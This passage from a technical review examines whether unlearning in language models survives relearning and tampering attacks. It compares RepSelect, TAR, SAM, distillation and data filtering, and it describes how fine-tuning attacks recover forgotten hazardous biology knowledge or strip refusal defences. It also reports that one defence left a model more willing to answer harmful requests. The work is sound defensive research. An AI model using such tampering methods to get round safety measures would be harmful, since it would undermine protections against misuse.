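The largest weight changes therefore tend to fall along directions in which the activations are large for many tokens. Such directions can be found with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along each. Unlearning and relearning use similar text, so both should change the weights mainly along the top-ranked directions.

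*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured this in Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent shifted the activations mostly along the top few directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the shift there but much less of it elsewhere. The paper derives an approximate law for the share of the shift that T steps of relearning reverse along direction k:

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

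Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the shift along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The derivation treats the network as linear in its weights and assumes that the attacker's text has the same main directions as the forget set.

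Sondej and colleagues simulated an attack by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for 50 steps, using WMDP's biology material. They measured how the weight update in one layer was divided among the leading activation directions. The top 50 directions accounted for 34% of the attacker's update, 33% to 41% of the updates made by existing unlearning methods, and about 6% of the update made by their own method, RepSelect. On Qwen3.5-9B, the shares for the attacker and existing methods were higher, at 50% to 62%, and RepSelect's was about 4%.

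These percentages show that the attacker and the older methods concentrate on the same group of directions, as expected of any two updates computed from similar text. They don't show that the attack reverses the edit within that group, and they leave out any part of an update outside the directions analysed. RepSelect's low figure isn't evidence for the explanation either, since the method is designed to avoid those directions.

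Sondej and colleagues add that the top directions hold general content shared with the retain set, and that the lower ones are specific to the forget set. The top directions do correspond to common words and to the broad vocabulary of the subject, but by share of variance they are more distinctive of the forget set than the lower ones. In the paper's figures, the top ten directions account for 19.3% of the variance on forget-set text and 4.5% on retain-set text, a ratio of more than four, compared with 1.4 for directions ranked 300 to 400. It is safer to say that changing a top direction disturbs more of the model's activity on every kind of text.

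### RepSelect

RepSelect makes most of its changes outside the top directions. It adds up the gradient for each layer over the whole forget set, with its temporary LoRA adapter switched on, and then applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the gradient matrix into separate directions with strengths $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$:

$$G=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top$$

By default the method weakens the 512 strongest directions and leaves the others alone. It does this once for the activations and once for the output gradients, which together replace each of the 512 strengths with

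$$\sigma_i'=\frac{\sigma_{512}^2}{\sigma_i}$$

This reverses their order of strength. If the 512th direction has strength 1, a direction of strength 10 ends up at 0.1 and one of strength 2 at 0.5. RepSelect then makes a single update with the filtered gradient. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

An unlearning method can always make a model forget more by doing more damage, so Sondej and colleagues set the same limit on disruption for every method. They measured how far the model's next-token predictions on 128 ordinary Wikipedia passages had drifted from the original's, and stopped unlearning when this drift, measured as KL divergence, passed 0.01. They tried 30 settings for each method and chose those that best withstood fine-tuning. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on material from the forgotten subject that did not overlap with the test questions, and recorded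 the highest answer probability reached in any epoch.

This comparison covered three models and five datasets, which included hazardous knowledge, facts about famous people, flattery and abusive replies about animals. In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered the answer probability after the attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, with a median of 10. On WMDP's biology material, for example, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answers an average token probability of 16.8% after the attack. NPO lowered this by 2 points, to 14.8%, and RepSelect lowered it by 13 points, to 3.8%.

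The ratios are large partly because the older methods achieved so little within the budget. NPO had reached only 13.7% before the attack, and relearning raised that by about one point. RepSelect rose slightly more, from 2.0% to 3.8%. On this dataset, RepSelect did better mainly because it forgot more for the same amount of damage, so the result is weaker evidence of how easily an attacker can reverse each method. The older methods stayed above 11% even when the allowed drift was thirty times larger. RepSelect fell to 0.5% at that limit, but its MMLU accuracy dropped from about 71% to 49%.

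The abusive replies are better evidence about reversibility, because the older methods initially produced about as much forgetting there as RepSelect, but the attack reversed almost all of it. RepSelect's advantage was modest in absolute terms. After unlearning with RepSelect, Llama's probability of giving the abusive reply rose from 12.8% to 17.8% under fine-tuning, higher than the original model's 15.6% before any attack.

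### Changing the directions on purpose

Sondej and colleagues tested the supposed cause directly by restricting the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Updates in the lower-ranked bands generally made the model forget more before the attack, and relearning recovered less of what it had forgotten. On Qwen3.5-9B, updates in the higher-ranked bands suppressed the abusive replies better at first, but that suppression was easier to reverse.

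*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* made a similar comparison by excluding the top directions, the same number of middle ones or the same number of random ones from the unlearning loss. It then applied Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy after the attack was 31.6% when the loss excluded the top directions, 36.9% when it excluded middle ones and 37.6% when it excluded random ones. On the biology questions, accuracy was 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7% respectively. This order matches the explanation's prediction, though the differences are small.

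The same paper reports results on Deeb and Roger's Years dataset of historical dates, where the original model scored 68.4%. The paper's filter removes top directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. An older filter, a forerunner of RepSelect by two of RepSelect's authors, removes them from the gradient.

| Method | Before attack | After retraining on other dates |
|---|---|---|
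| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU with activation filter | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| RMU with gradient filter | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 33.7% |

Filtering the gradient accounted for most of the effect. On the two WMDP subjects, the activation filter alone lowered RMU's score after the attack by only about one point. This small drop is compatible with the explanation, because a filter on the loss does not fully control which weights the update changes.

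One of RepSelect's follow-up experiments suggests that the method may instead work largely because it does less collateral damage for the same amount of forgetting. The recommended version now finds the strong directions from the retain set instead of the forget set, and weakens them by the square of their strength. With squared strengths, switching to the retain set lowered the answer probability after an attack on Qwen3.5-9B from 37.5% to 23.8% for facts about famous people. The argument for this version doesn't involve an attacker. It shows that, for a given amount of change on retain-set text, the update that forgets most divides each direction by its variance on that text.

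### An attack designed for RepSelect

An attacker who knows how RepSelect works might train in the directions it uses. Sondej and colleagues built an adaptive attack that does this by estimating the strong directions from the attacker's own data and applying RepSelect's filter to every relearning update. The table gives the highest average token probability of the forgotten answers or abusive replies over ten epochs.

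| Model and forgotten material | No attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abusive replies | 12.8% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 2.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, abusive replies | 9.0% | 18.3% | 10.2% |

Knowing the defence did not help this attacker, but the adaptive attack was weak against every method. Even the original Llama model's answer probability on biology rose only from 16.0% to 16.4%. Training with the strong directions suppressed seems to be a poor way to teach a model anything, which partly supports the idea that such edits are hard to reverse. But the attack hardly worked on any model, so we can't learn much from it about this one defence.

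A mathematical argument in the same paper has a similar gap. If the attacker's update is proportional to the forget-set gradient and RepSelect avoids the top k directions completely, the share of the attack that touches RepSelect's edit is

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

If the top directions hold 95% of the squared strength, only 5% of the attack can interfere. But an attacker doesn't have to reverse the edit to restore an answer. Later layers depend on earlier ones in complicated ways, so relearning may restore the answer through other computations and leave the edited directions unchanged.

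### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations imply that an unlearned model can have a low forget score even though its weights are close to ones that produce the answers. They differ on which weight changes would restore those answers.

SAM guards against the steepest direction, whatever data an attacker has. If steepness alone explained recovery, the attacker's choice of text would matter only through how far it moved the model in that direction. The shared-directions explanation predicts more recovery from text that produces activations like those on the forget set, which fits the success of general biology papers against RMU. It fits less well with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on news, film reviews or mathematics undid RMU almost completely. If the top directions also carry common words such as "the" and "in", which all English text uses, that could explain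 the finding, but it would also imply that almost any fine-tuning should restore the knowledge. In Sondej and colleagues' tests, training on Wikipedia restored almost none of it to models unlearned with NPO or RepSelect.

The invariance explanation accounts for resistance to ordinary fine-tuning but not to relearning, because a model whose gradient is near zero on school mathematics can still have a large gradient on biology. Yet ILU also reduced relearning, and SAM also reduced recovery from unrelated tasks. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, adding either method to NPO helped against both attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that their penalty may smooth the loss, in which case the two methods could work for the same reason. Another possibility is that both make the model forget more thoroughly in some way that the initial multiple-choice score does not measure.

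Adding random noise to the weights would distinguish the explanations better than another relearning test. The layer that Sondej and colleagues examined has 4,096 input directions, so only about 1% of the noise's squared length would lie in the top 50. Noise as large as an attacker's update should therefore restore very little forgotten knowledge if those 50 directions are what matters, but a good deal if the forget loss is steep in most directions, as the plots along random directions suggest.

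Direct comparisons so far favour choosing the directions over smoothing the loss. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that SAM's benefits were inconsistent and often came with lower utility. When Sondej and colleagues added SAM to NPO under their disruption budget, the answer probability after relearning was 15.6%, slightly worse than the 14.8% for NPO alone. They used the settings they had tuned for plain NPO, which may have put SAM at a disadvantage. NPO had also produced so little forgetting within the budget that SAM had almost none to protect. There was much more forgetting to protect in Fan, Jia and colleagues' experiments, but their models had already lost about a quarter of their MMLU accuracy.

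## Do methods built to resist tampering hold against stronger attacks?

SAM simulates a relearning attack with one tiny step. Simulating a longer attack might prepare a model better, so some methods simulate a whole fine-tuning run at every step of training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best known of these methods, tampering attack resistance (TAR), which is designed for models whose weights anyone can download.

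### Rehearsing the attack

TAR begins with ordinary unlearning, which pushes the activations on forget-set text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. The main stage then trains the model in two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the current weights for 64 steps to recover the knowledge. The outer loop measures what the attacked copy can do, then changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is

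$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\ell_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_f\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;\mathcal{D}_r)$$

The first term is the tamper-resistance loss, averaged over simulated attacks that use different training data. The second term keeps the model's predictions and activations on retain-set text close to what they were. The outer loop runs for 750 steps.

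TAR approximates the update by treating the attack as a fixed shift Δ, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ, and applying the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the original weights. An exact update would take a lot of computation, because it would have to trace how each original weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack. SAM uses the same approximation with a much smaller Δ.

When the outer loop raised the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss then fell again and the attacker recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token. With this loss, the model eventually withstood all 64 steps.

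*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and tested 28 such attacks. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and tests up to 26 attacks, which run for 500 steps by default. The attacks differ in data, learning rate, optimizer and whether training changes all the weights or only an adapter. The table gives WMDP accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over the attacks.

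| Subject | Original model | RMU, before attack | RMU, after | TAR, before attack | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The attacks reversed nearly all of RMU's forgetting, while the TAR models' accuracy stayed fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. But TAR lowered accuracy on exam subjects unrelated to the forgotten one by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained an adapter and against some learning rates not used in its training.

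Latent adversarial training rehearses an attack on the activations instead of the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell_f(\theta;\,h+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

At each training step, an inner search finds a disturbance δ to the hidden activations h that makes the model produce the forgotten material. Training then updates the weights so that the model withholds the material despite the disturbance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as similar to TAR, but with a different kind of simulated attacker. Its version used four search steps per training step, so it needs far less computation than 64 steps of fine-tuning.

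There is only weak evidence that the method protects against changes to the weights. In Che and colleagues' comparison, adding it to RMU gave no better protection against the best model-level attack than RMU alone. O'Brien and colleagues added it to circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which makes the activations on forget-set text perpendicular to their original direction. The combination tended to resist some prompt attacks better than circuit breaking alone, but otherwise the two performed about equally well.

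### Small changes to the test

Qi and colleagues repeated some of TAR's tests on the models that Tamirisa's team had released. They first reran three fine-tuning attacks from the original paper with its code, changing only the order of the training examples. The code had kept this order fixed, so repeating an attack always gave the same result.

The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, with a different random order each time. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

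They then replaced the original team's training program with a widely used one, which made the attacks more reliable. Adjusting the learning rate schedule made them more reliable still. Neither change noticeably increased the compute the attacks needed.

Judging by the loss curves, the original attacks probably failed because their first gradients were so large that the updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A gentler start avoided most of this damage, and the loss then fell smoothly towards zero. TAR's resistance therefore seems to depend partly on unstable training, which is similar to the failure that Tamirisa and colleagues chose their loss to prevent.

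TAR had not removed the knowledge either. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on biology text from the retain set, which does not contain the forgotten material, and its accuracy on the WMDP questions largely returned.

The first released version of TAR was also sensitive to the form of the prompt. It scored about 25% when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but above 45% when the evaluator put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so the higher score is weak evidence of knowledge. The scores above 60% after fine-tuning are much harder to explain this way.

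A second version, trained after the team had removed stray biology text from the retain set, no longer had this weakness. But it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Both versions had lost abilities that the original tests did not measure:

| Test | Original model | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic subjects | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
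| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The last row shows that training the model to withhold one kind of knowledge also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests in general. This may be because the new training undid some of its earlier training to refuse.

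RepNoise failed in much the same way. Deeb and Roger had already broken it by searching for better training settings. Its developers had tested whether the model would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. With shuffled data, the best of five attacks made the defended model almost as compliant as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates tested. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also undid much of the protection. About three quarters of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train the defence, so the original test was weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar requests.

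### Why one attack setting can flatter a defence

An attacker can run an attack many times and keep the best model. If an attack succeeds in three runs out of ten, a single test will probably miss it, but five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker can also vary the learning rate, optimizer and dataset. An evaluator who fixes all of these tests only one of many possible combinations, while an attacker can use the best combination anyone has found.

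Averaging over attacks can also hide a failure. Two of the 28 attacks in TAR's original evaluation trained an adapter, and these largely broke the defence. Suppose they raised accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 27%. The average would be just under 30%, which looks like near-perfect resistance, even though an attacker could reach 65% by using an adapter. Twenty of the 28 attacks were also variations on one method with one dataset, so they provided much less independent evidence than 20 unrelated attacks would have.

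TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' test of refusal after tampering, searches for strong attacks automatically. A program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of the 21 models and nine attacks, for a total of 7,560 runs. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result whose loss of MMLU-Pro accuracy stayed within their 10% limit. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and usefully they comply.

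For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, among them TAR, latent adversarial training and circuit breaking. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which extends circuit breaking, reduced harm after ordinary fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did almost nothing against malicious fine-tuning.

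Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three base models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. In more limited tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the versions with eight billion.

One experiment shows how a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues limited an adapter attack to 64 steps and to training data that was only 2% harmful. They tuned two defences against the strongest attack they could find within those limits, then searched for attacks again.

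| Model and defence | Limited attack, undefended | Limited attack, defended | Full-strength attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

Booster offers little protection once the weights are public, although it appears to nearly solve the problem on Qwen in the first two columns. It may still be useful to a company that controls its customers' fine-tuning and screens out most harmful data, because its customers face limits of this kind.

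These results concern refusal, and a model trained to refuse usually still has the knowledge, so they can't show that every unlearning method would fail as badly. But tests of forgetting have the same problem, and the search would be just as useful for them. *TamperTest* (2026) adds measurements throughout each fine-tuning run and combines them into one score, the tamper resistance integral. This could catch brief recoveries like those in Hu and colleagues' TOFU test.

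### When a broken model looks robust

TAR withstood model-level attacks best in Che and colleagues' comparison, with an accuracy of 0.36 after the most effective attack. But the TAR model scored only 0.12 out of 1 on MT-Bench, the test of long written answers.

A model in this condition can resist relearning for reasons unrelated to the forgotten facts. Fine-tuning has to repair the model's ability to read a question and write an answer before any surviving knowledge can show, and a short attack may end too soon. Large, unstable gradients may also damage the model further. In either case, its score stays close to guessing.

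The prompt format can affect how large this damage looks. Qi and colleagues gave the second TAR version an MT-Bench score of 5.3 out of 10 when the prompt included the marker that normally opens a text, and 2.3 when it did not. The original model scored 6.8 with the marker. Evaluators therefore need to check a low fluency score with another prompt format before concluding that the model has collapsed.

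Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to tell targeted change from collapse by looking at the weights. Their main measure, concept Fisher or CoFi, estimates how strongly the prediction loss on a set of texts $\mathcal{C}$ depends on each weight:

$$s_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{C}}\Big[\big(\partial_{\theta_i}\,\ell_\theta(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

They compute this before and after unlearning and express the size of the difference as a percentage of the original:

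$$\Delta\text{CoFi}=100\%\times\frac{\|s(\theta_u)-s(\theta)\|}{\|s(\theta)\|}$$

TRIAGE repeats the calculation for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep, and for Wikipedia text. A targeted method should produce a large change on the forget set and much smaller changes on the other two. If the change on Wikipedia text is at least three quarters of the larger change on the other two sets, TRIAGE classes the update as globally destructive. If no set shows a change of more than 1.5%, it classes the update as having no effect.

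Ataee and Triantafillou applied a fixed amount of relearning to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the rise in accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Methods | CoFi change on forget set | CoFi change on Wikipedia | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
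| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The six results in the first and last rows are not evidence that a method removed the knowledge, even though the models regained far less accuracy than the 27.4 points regained with RMU. The methods in the first row had hardly lowered accuracy, so there was little to regain, and those in the last row had damaged the whole model.

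Across the 11 models, those with a larger CoFi change on the forget set tended to show more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). Part of this correlation is trivial, since models that had forgotten nothing had both low change and low recovery. The five methods in the middle row are too few to show whether CoFi predicts how reversible real forgetting is.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a simpler test, also identifies the collapsed models in this experiment. It rose about 100- to 1,000-fold for the three methods in the last row, and by at most about 10% for the five in the middle. TRIAGE is more useful for assessing damage to neighbouring knowledge. DPO, for example, changed the model's sensitivity to related material by 17.8%, although accuracy on that material fell by only 6.6% of its original value. But Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether such a change reflects hidden damage or has no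 practical consequence. Nobody can check the measure directly, because there is no independent record of where a model stores a subject.

### Copying the behaviour into new weights

TAR and the methods compared in TRIAGE all start from weights that hold the knowledge to be unlearned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this starting point matters even when unlearning looks perfect from the model's outputs.

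They trained a small language model on English and Korean, with Korean as the forget set, and a comparison model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the comparison model's token probabilities on both languages, until the two hardly differed. A third model, which started from random weights, received the same training. This kind of copying is called distillation. It minimizes the difference between the predictions of a teacher and a student:

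$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

All three models now gave nearly the same outputs. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned them on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, but the student that had started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the comparison model. A second experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had proved that two models can have identical outputs while only one still contains the old features, and these models, produced by ordinary training, came very close to that case.

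Developers normally have no comparison model to copy, so Lee and colleagues trained a student model to imitate an unlearned teacher. The student learns the teacher's suppressed behaviour but does not inherit its weights. This distillation made all three unlearning methods they tried more resistant to relearning, sometimes almost as resistant as training on filtered data. It worked least well when the teacher was poor. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget, while the best teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

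Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise of the kind normally used to start training. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α made the model more robust but more expensive to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

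Those figures come from small models trained for the experiment. The language model had 100 million weights, and half its training data was in the language it had to forget. On Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion weights, UNDO improved resistance to seven relearning attacks on WMDP, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average. Other robust methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of its pretraining data. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the stronger result from the small models holds for a large model with full distillation.

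Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Applying unlearning to the large model before distilling it would add little to their costs.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, as long as the filter catches the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might concern the hazardous biology in WMDP. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering with both steps took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they saw no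 loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this attack better than circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject, as expected if the models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

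Because of the longest-answer trick, O'Brien and colleagues removed the WMDP biology questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version that shows the model each answer separately and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. Optimised changes to the activations raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice questions but not in the second version, so these attacks may have made the models better at guessing instead of revealing knowledge of biology.

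O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the protection by having a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and adding these false versions to the training data. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them with the style of the test.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. The larger limitation is that filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot help with a model that already exists, or with a person who asks after training for their data to be deleted.

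Even a model that never learned a subject can be taught it, so forgetting alone can at best make relearning as slow as learning the subject for the first time. TAR tries to make the subject harder to learn than it would be for an ordinary model, but Qi and colleagues' results suggest that it falls well short. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who can spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost, because such attackers could train their own model.

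The attack on the filtered models was very far from that limit. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number used in pretraining, and took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. Each fine-tuning step costs more for a larger model, but larger models might also need fewer steps to learn the same material. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size, so it is unclear whether filtering would give a much larger model more protection or less.

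## What should a claim of robust forgetting say?

O'Brien and colleagues reported that they attacked their filtered models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject. A reader can repeat that attack, or decide that a real attacker could train for longer. The word "robust" alone doesn't give a reader enough information to do either, and its meaning can shift within a single paper. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call BLADE robust because its scores held steady when the forget set was four times larger and when they unlearned four batches of text one after another. BLADE also withstood four kinds of attack that don't change the weights, including jailbreaks and automatically optimised text, but its scores fell sharply when they retrained the model on the forget set.

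### What a failed attack shows

A well-controlled attack that recovers the knowledge shows that the model had not forgotten it, however many other attacks failed, because a failed attack shows only that it did not work with the data and settings used.

Even that may be too strong a claim if the result depends on the random order of the training examples. An attack that works 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate above 10% with the same confidence takes about 30 failures in a row.

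A claim of robust forgetting is therefore a claim about a maximum:

$$K_{\max}=\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}(B)}K\big(A(\theta_u)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{utility of }A(\theta_u)\ \ge\ u$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is a named class of attacks that fit the attack budget B, K is the score on the forgotten knowledge, and u is the lowest utility at which the attacked model would still be worth having. This expression is the attacker's part of Deeb and Roger's objective, with the limits on the attack stated explicitly.

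Evaluators can usually run only some of the attacks in a class, so the highest score they observe is a lower bound on $K_{\max}$. The two are equal if the class contains only the runs they carried out. For example, if none of 18 runs got above 0.60, the claim that no fine-tuning of up to six epochs gets above 0.60 is still a prediction about runs nobody has tried.

### What to name

The claim should first state what knowledge was targeted. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, from unlearning in a stricter sense, which removes a whole concept or ability. They place TOFU and the news part of MUSE close to untraining, WMDP under unlearning, and the Harry Potter novels in between. A model that has lost the influence of one news article may still know about the event from other articles, which is a failure only if the aim was to remove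 knowledge of the event. The claim should also state whether the model learned the material in pretraining, since facts inserted afterwards seem easier to remove.

The claim should also state the attacker's access and data, including any overlap between the attack data and the test data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* retrains the model on 80% of the forget set and tests it on the other 20%. Sondej and colleagues use three separate sets, and for WMDP's biology material these contain 567 items for unlearning, 282 for the attack and 95 for the test.

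The number of steps is hard to interpret unless the claim also gives the learning rates tried and the point at which the evaluator scored the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* smooths the scores over the run before taking the highest, which reduces the effect of noise.

The unlearning method's settings also affect the result. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared two methods on a model that reads images, giving both the same settings in each comparison, and reached contradictory conclusions about which was better. It recommends searching for the best settings for each method separately. If that search uses the same attack as the final test, the claim should say so. Sondej and colleagues chose every method's settings for resistance to fine-tuning, so an attack not used in that choice would be a harder test.

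The same result can sound small or large depending on the unit of measurement. After an attack, the average token probability of abusive replies was about 13% lower with RepSelect than in the original model. Sondej and colleagues point out that over a 50-token reply, this leaves about 0.1% of the original probability, because $0.87^{50}\approx0.001$. That figure is for one exact wording, though, and the model could still give an abusive reply in other words.

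A claim of robust forgetting should also state how much utility the model may lose in an attack. When Hossain and colleagues raised this limit from 10% to 20% of the model's exam score, the worst results got worse, especially for two small Qwen models. The same attack can therefore count as a failure under one limit and a success under the other. The claim should also report the unlearned model's own utility, so that readers can check that it doesn't resist attacks just because it is broken.

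Finally, the claim should name the control model and say whether anyone designed an attack with knowledge of the defence. It also helps to say who ran the attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other teams found that state-of-the-art defences resist several hundred.

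### One result measured four ways

Suppose a developer makes a model forget the dates of several hundred public events. Its accuracy on four-option questions about the dates falls from 0.70 to 0.30, and retraining it on other forgotten dates raises accuracy to 0.60. The original model scores 0.72 after the same retraining, and random guessing would score 0.25.

The rise is 0.60 − 0.30, or 0.30. The share of lost accuracy regained is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is 0.60/0.72, or 83%. Subtracting the score for guessing from both parts of that fraction gives 0.35/0.47, or 74%. All four figures are correct, but each can mislead on its own, as two more invented models show.

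| Model | Before attack | After attack | Rise | Lost accuracy regained | Recovery rate | Recovery rate above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 75% | 83% | 74% |
| One that hardly forgot | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 50% | 94% | 91% |
| One that forgot nearly everything | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 9% | 42% | 11% |

The rise alone would rank the model that hardly forgot anything as the most robust of the three. The plain recovery rate makes the third model appear to have kept nearly half of its knowledge, although most of its score comes from guessing. The share of lost accuracy regained ranks the three sensibly, but it becomes unstable when little accuracy was lost, because a point or two of noise is then a large fraction of the loss. Fan and colleagues base their overall robustness ranking on the rise under each attack, so a method can rank higher by forgetting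 less, though they report effectiveness and utility in a separate ranking.

The safest approach is to publish the underlying scores, from which readers can calculate any of these measures, and the number of test questions. With 300 questions, an accuracy of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.055, so the share regained could be from 61% to 89%.

This model never got back to 0.70, but if the developer described it only as "robust to relearning", the claim would leave out the details in the table below.

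| What to name | In this example |
|---|---|
| Target knowledge and origin | Dates of public events, from pretraining |
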